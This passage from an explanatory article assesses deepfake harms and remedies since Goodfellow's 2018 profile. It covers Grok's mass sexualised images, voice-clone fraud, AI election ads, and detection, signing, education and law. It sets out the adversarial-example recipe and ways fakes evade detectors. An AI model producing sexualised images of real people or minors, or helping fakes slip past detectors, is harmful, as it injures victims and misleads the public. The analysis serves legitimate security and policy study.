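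The numbers have since grown far larger. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had produced in that time.

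The group's definition included people in swimwear, and its researchers could not tell from the finished pictures whether the subjects had agreed, so the total is not a count of images made without consent. But if even one in a hundred showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 30,000 images from a single service, about twice the number of videos Deeptrace had found across the internet.

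### Fraud and share prices

Criminals began using cloned voices within months of Giles's second article. In 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a phone call from someone he thought was the chief executive of its German parent company. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, attributed the voice to AI software.

A much larger case followed in early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. All of them were fakes, and the employee sent the fraudsters about HK$200 million, or US$25 million. This is close to the scheme Giles described in 2019, since the employee had first received a suspicious message and the video call removed the employee's doubts.

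These cases show that the danger is real, but not how common such fraud is. Companies have reasons to keep their losses quiet, and people who have spoken to a fraudster by phone often can't tell whether the voice was cloned or just a good imitation.

The evidence on share prices is weaker. On 22 May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, dipped by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after officials denied the story. Ten years earlier, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. That report had no picture, yet the index briefly fell by almost 1%. A trusted account may matter more to traders than a convincing image. Neither incident involved a faked announcement by a chief executive, which is what Giles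 had in mind.

### Elections

The 2026 US midterm elections are the largest test so far of the profile's warning about politics. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, kept a running list of ads made at least partly with AI. Its staff found them by following news reports, searching for disclaimers, and looking for signs of AI in the ads they were already monitoring. They took estimates of how much sponsors spent to show each ad from AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising.

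The Wesleyan Media Project published the first results in May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and updated them in September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reported the figures up to 11 October in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

| Count published | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
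|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% |

The true numbers are probably higher, because no federal rule requires campaigns to label such ads and coders can miss subtle uses of AI. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 elections. The ratio is so large partly because the Wesleyan group had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024.

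Deck also attributes 90% of the ads to groups affiliated with the Republican Party, but this may be their share of the money. Wright (2026), in *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere*, reported that Republicans and their allies had spent $169 million, which is 90% of $187 million. In October they had accounted for 88% of the spending but only 81% of the ads.

None of these figures measures deception. Campaigns would have spent much of the money on advertising anyway, and the count includes ads that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Other ads invented a candidate's words. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a made-up monologue about God and gender. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and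 positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes another ad, viewed millions of times, in which a conservative group made Talarico appear to wear a dress and sing about transgender children.

Talarico won even though he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election, according to Javaid (2026) in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. His victory shows that such ads don't reliably make a candidate lose, but he might have won by more without them. The Republicans' losses elsewhere are also weak evidence, because the party spent the most on AI ads but may have lost for unrelated reasons. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the ads.

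Earlier research also gives reasons to doubt the worst fears. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide, collected by the magazine WIRED. Half were not meant to deceive anyone. Some candidates, for example, used AI to translate their own speeches. For the deceptive uses, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the makers could have produced something just as misleading without AI, at little cost. The collection was not a random sample, so the exact proportion means little. But if misleading people was already cheap, cheaper fakes would not make much difference, which challenges the argument that Brundage and colleagues made in 2018.

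False news does not need fake pictures either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts how OpenAI discovered an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them, which shows that the operation deceived editors, but not that it changed any reader's vote.

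Experts told CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) that AI may have done more harm by deepening divisions and eroding trust than by changing the result. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, made a similar argument to Rogelberg. He said that some voters may absorb a false claim even when they recognise the ad as AI, while others may decide that they can't believe anything. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises survey data, presented at a conference just before the vote, which found that election officials share this concern about public trust. These are informed worries rather than measurements, and because trust can fall for many other reasons, its loss will be even harder to trace to AI than a lost election.

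## What did Goodfellow say about misuse, and have his remedies worked?

Goodfellow was already warning about convincing fakes before Giles interviewed him. The Economist's *Fake news evolves* (2017) gives his estimate, from that July, that very plausible fake YouTube videos might be possible within three years. The magazine illustrated the then state of the art with a wobbly, pixelated clip by the artist Mario Klingemann. He had used a GAN to make a young Françoise Hardy, the French singer, speak with the voice of Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Donald Trump.

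In November 2017, Goodfellow said in MIT Technology Review's *AI Could Set Us Back 100 Years* that it had been "a little bit of a fluke, historically" that people could rely on video as evidence. He said societies had once managed without photographs and video, and might have to get used to that again. He also said people were already faking pictures with Photoshop, and AI was speeding up what they could already do.

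In Giles's profile, published in MIT Technology Review in February 2018, Goodfellow said that in earlier waves of innovation, technologists had treated security and privacy as an afterthought and given attackers a significant lead. He didn't expect technology alone to solve the problem of fakery. He wanted children to learn critical thinking through classes such as speech and debate, where they practise making misleading claims as well as persuasive true ones.

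In April 2019 Goodfellow told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he was much less concerned about 20 years ahead than about the next few years, when people would go through a "bumpy cultural transition". After that, he thought, most people would understand that seeing a video of something doesn't make it real, and they would expect a cryptographic signature or some other proof of origin. He did not think anyone would ever be able to tell for certain from the pixels alone whether a photo was real. He also saw a danger in good detectors, because a fake that fools one becomes more credible than if the detector had never existed.

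These positions are compatible, but the emphasis changed. In 2018 Goodfellow ruled out a purely technological fix, and the signatures he described in 2019 still depend on people learning to distrust unsigned video. But when Fridman asked whether authentication would eventually win out, he said yes, and his answer about deepfakes didn't mention schools. He was more hopeful about technology than the profile suggests, as long as it was used for verifying real files rather than detecting fake ones.

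In November 2025 Goodfellow told Bauman that AI fakes can now be good enough that it is really hard to tell they are fake. He was explaining the ideal outcome of GAN training, in which the discriminator can do no better than chance, and recalled that this had seemed theoretical to most people in 2014.

### Was he working against people who misuse GANs?

Giles writes that Goodfellow spent much of his time opposing people who wanted to use GANs "for evil ends". His published security work from that period is mostly about protecting machine-learning systems from people who try to fool them, rather than detecting fake videos.

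Goodfellow (2018) distinguished three subjects in *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning*, a talk he gave at the RSA security conference two months after the profile. Defenders can use machine learning, for example to detect malware. Attackers can use it to guess passwords or write fake reviews. Attackers can also target the machine-learning system itself. Fake video belongs to the second category, while Goodfellow's best-known security research concerns the third.

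That research deals with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misreads them. In 2014 Goodfellow and two colleagues published a simple recipe for making them:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here x is the original image and J measures the network's error on it. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the error. The attacker shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that increases it. Each change is invisible, but the effects of many thousands of them add up inside the network. In the paper's example, a network that had recognised a panda with 58% confidence classified the altered picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

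An obvious defence is to train the network on such altered images with the correct labels. Goodfellow said in 2019 that a network trained to resist strong attacks tends to become less accurate on ordinary images. Researchers had also made recordings that sounded to people like normal speech with some rustling, but that a phone recognised as a completely different sentence.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) summarises another lecture he gave that year, on defences against adversarial examples. He also co-wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which criticises the field for studying attacks without asking who would carry them out. It argues that researchers who claim a security purpose should describe at least one realistic case with a motivated attacker.

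This work overlaps somewhat with the misuse of GANs. Giles mentions attackers who use GANs to get malware past security software, which is an attack on a machine-learning system. Someone could also add an adversarial pattern to a fake video to get it past a detector. But most of the work would have been just as necessary without GANs, so the profile's claim is only loosely true.

### Can software spot the fakes?

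The detection expert in the profile is Hany Farid, then at Dartmouth College. According to Giles, Farid looked for slight changes in the colour of a face caused by breathing. Breathing is probably the wrong cause, since *Physiologically-based detection of computer generated faces in video* (Conotter, Bodnari and colleagues, 2014), which Farid co-wrote, attributes the changes to blood flow and the pulse.

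Each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, which then absorbs slightly more light. A program can average the colour of the face in every frame and look for a rhythm of between 0.7 and 4 beats per second. One standard method, CHROM, divides the red, green and blue values by their averages over time and combines them into two mixtures:

X = 3R − 2G

Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B

It then scales Y to vary by the same amount as X and subtracts it from X. This removes much of the variation that affects both mixtures alike, such as a change in brightness, and leaves a trace in which the pulse is easier to see.

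Farid expected GANs to adapt, and told Giles, "We're fundamentally in a weak position." He said in The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Looks Can Be Deceiving* (2019) that between 100 and 1,000 times as many people were developing ways to manipulate media as were working on detection.

A face-swapped video can have a pulse without the forger adding one. Researchers at a German institute filmed 12 people, some of them wired to heart monitors, and swapped their faces. The fakes kept the pulse of the person in the original footage, and the heart rate measured in them was on average within about two or three beats per minute of the true one. A face swap alters real footage frame by frame, so the colour changes can carry over along with the expression. In its announcement, the institute suggests that detectors should instead look at how blood flows through different parts of the face (Fraunhofer HHI, 2025).

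The method ought to work better on a video that software has animated from a single photograph, since there is no footage to supply a pulse. Harraq (2026), in *Pulse or Provenance?*, tested this case with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on CHROM traces did extremely well, but not because of the pulse:

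| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Colour of the face | 0.998 |
| Colour of the background | 0.998 |
| Face, heart-rate frequencies only | 0.943 |
| Face, faster changes only (4–12 per second) | 0.992 |
| Face, with the frames in random order | 0.521 |

The classifier detected fakes just as well from walls and curtains, which have no heartbeat, as from faces. When Harraq added an artificial pulse to the fakes, the classifier accepted 2.5% of them as real, up from 2.0%. When he added the fakes' rapid flicker to real videos, it rejected 99.8% of them. The flicker probably arises because the generator draws each frame from the same still picture, and nothing ties the small colour errors in one frame to those in the next.

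The detector failed on new material. After training on one collection of videos, it labelled 99.1% of the real videos in another collection as fake. It had largely learned to recognise where the videos came from. The classifiers were built for the experiment, not as commercial products, but the one published pulse detector in the test did little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.575.

Other kinds of detector have the same difficulty with unfamiliar material. Deepfake-Eval-2024 is a test collection of fakes that people had shared on social media. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that freely available detectors lost roughly half their AUC on it, a drop that would reduce a nearly perfect detector to guessing. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

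Newer generators have made fakes harder to detect. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated 2,420 clips of people speaking in public with seven recent video models and mixed them with 271 real ones. They tested nine detectors, all trained on an older collection of mainly altered faces. The detectors scored between 0.76 and 0.94 on a more familiar set of fakes, but only between 0.44 and 0.70 on the new one. Training on newer fakes might help, but a detector would then need retraining whenever a better generator appeared.

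Even a fairly good detector, one that judges 90% of real videos and 90% of fakes correctly, causes trouble. On a site where one video in 100 is fake, it would flag 90 of the 100 fakes in every 10,000 videos, along with 990 real videos. Goodfellow's warning follows from the same accuracy rates. If a viewer thinks a video is as likely to be real as fake, and the detector passes it, the viewer should now be 90% confident that it is real, even if it is one of the fakes the detector missed.

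Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that researchers have also been looking for the wrong fakes. Of 389 detection papers that addressed a particular threat, 276 dealt with video of public figures. Only one dealt with sexual images that people make of classmates or acquaintances, although these harm far more people. Raza considers this mismatch a bigger obstacle than the detectors' limited ability. The *DF26* results cast some doubt on that view, because the detectors failed on videos of public speaking, which the field had concentrated on.

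### Can people?

People are not much better. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort difficult images into real and artificial, and they were right 54% of the time. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, found that participants were 60% accurate on 36 short videos, half of them real. Participants often mistook real footage of natural environments for AI-generated video.

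In the *DF26* test, viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips. They could see some difference between the two, because they called 24% of the real clips fake, and guessing would have produced the same rate for real clips as for fakes. Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% as near chance, but with equal numbers of real and fake clips, viewers would have been right about 64% of the time overall. The clips lasted five seconds and had no sound, which took away clues that viewers normally have.

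Sound may not help much, though. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. In NOVA's *How AI Deepfakes Are Really Made*, Farid describes preparing three recordings for the programme, one of them a clone of his voice made from about three minutes of his speech. When he played them in the car on the way there, he wasn't sure which was the fake.

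Outside the laboratory, people can check who posted a video and whether anyone else has reported the event. Raza says that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users, rather than detection software, exposed most of the deepfakes that circulated during the 2024 elections. This supports Goodfellow's view that society would have to do much of the work, though the count leaves out fakes that nobody exposed.

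### Signing the real files

The alternative is to verify real recordings, as Goodfellow proposed in 2019 and The Economist had suggested two years earlier. A camera can do this with a pair of matching keys, one secret and one public:

1. The camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It uses the secret key, stored in its hardware, to turn the hash into a signature.
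3. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to that camera and that the file hasn't changed.

Farid was already recommending such a system in January 2019. In the version he described to The Pew Charitable Trusts, a phone app signs a video at the moment of recording and stores the signature on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. He liked that the burden falls on the person who makes the video rather than on everyone who watches it. He meant it for important recordings, such as political speeches and evidence of police misconduct.

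Goodfellow said a signature shows that somebody who knew the secret key signed the file, and a server can record when the file arrived. The signature doesn't show that the scene was real, since someone could point a signing camera at a screen. A state security agency might also plant its own key or extract one from a chip. He thought signing would still make forgery much harder for people with fewer resources. A missing signature doesn't prove anything either while most genuine recordings have none.

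In September 2025, a photographer found another weakness. One of Nikon's cameras would sign a picture it had not taken if he combined that picture with a new shot in multiple-exposure mode. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

Many companies now use a common standard called C2PA, which records a file's origin and later edits. Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, add this record to every photo taken with their standard camera app. Goodfellow had imagined every phone signing everything, which is still some way off. A larger problem is that the record may never reach viewers, because platforms can remove it or fail to display it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI video that carried a C2PA record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any indication that it was not real.

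### Teaching people to doubt

Short lessons can make people better at spotting particular fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) describes an experiment on faces made with Nvidia's StyleGAN. Some participants learned about typical visual flaws, others saw how the software produces a face, and a third group did both. All three groups became more accurate and confident than untrained people.

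The size of such gains matters because people start from a low level. Katie Gray and colleagues (2025) tested 664 people on StyleGAN faces. Untrained participants with ordinary face-recognition skills identified only 31% of the fakes, worse than guessing, because the fakes looked more real to them than real faces did. After five minutes of training on flaws such as odd hairlines and the wrong number of teeth, the figure was 51%. People with exceptional face-recognition skills went from 41% to 64%. The training also goes out of date as developers fix these flaws.

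Goodfellow's own suggestion was broader, and debate does seem to improve reasoning. Beth Schueler and Katherine Larned (2023) compared the results of about 3,500 students in Boston's public schools before and after they joined debate teams. They estimated that debate raised English scores by 0.13 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The gains were larger in analytical skills than in rote ones, and largest for students who had been doing worst.

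The students chose to join, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. The researchers also measured reading, not resistance to fake video. A good debater may notice that a claim doesn't follow from the evidence, but that is little help if the evidence is a convincing forgery. Farid's 2019 advice to slow down and look at a fact-checking site before sharing was more directly useful for that problem.

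### What the law adds

Goodfellow did not mention legislation in any of these statements, though it is the remedy best suited to sexual images made without consent. Detection, signatures and education help people avoid being deceived, but deception is not the main harm of such images.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum prison term is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't. That duty did not apply when Grok produced its sexualised images in January 2026. The Act doesn't depend on detection software, since victims can report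 images, but they have to know the images exist, which is less likely when people share them in private groups.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide image, audio or video generators to mark the output in a form that software can read. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, with looser rules for art and satire. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. Labels could make political advertising more transparent, but they won't stop fraudsters who are already breaking the law, like those who deceived Arup's employee.
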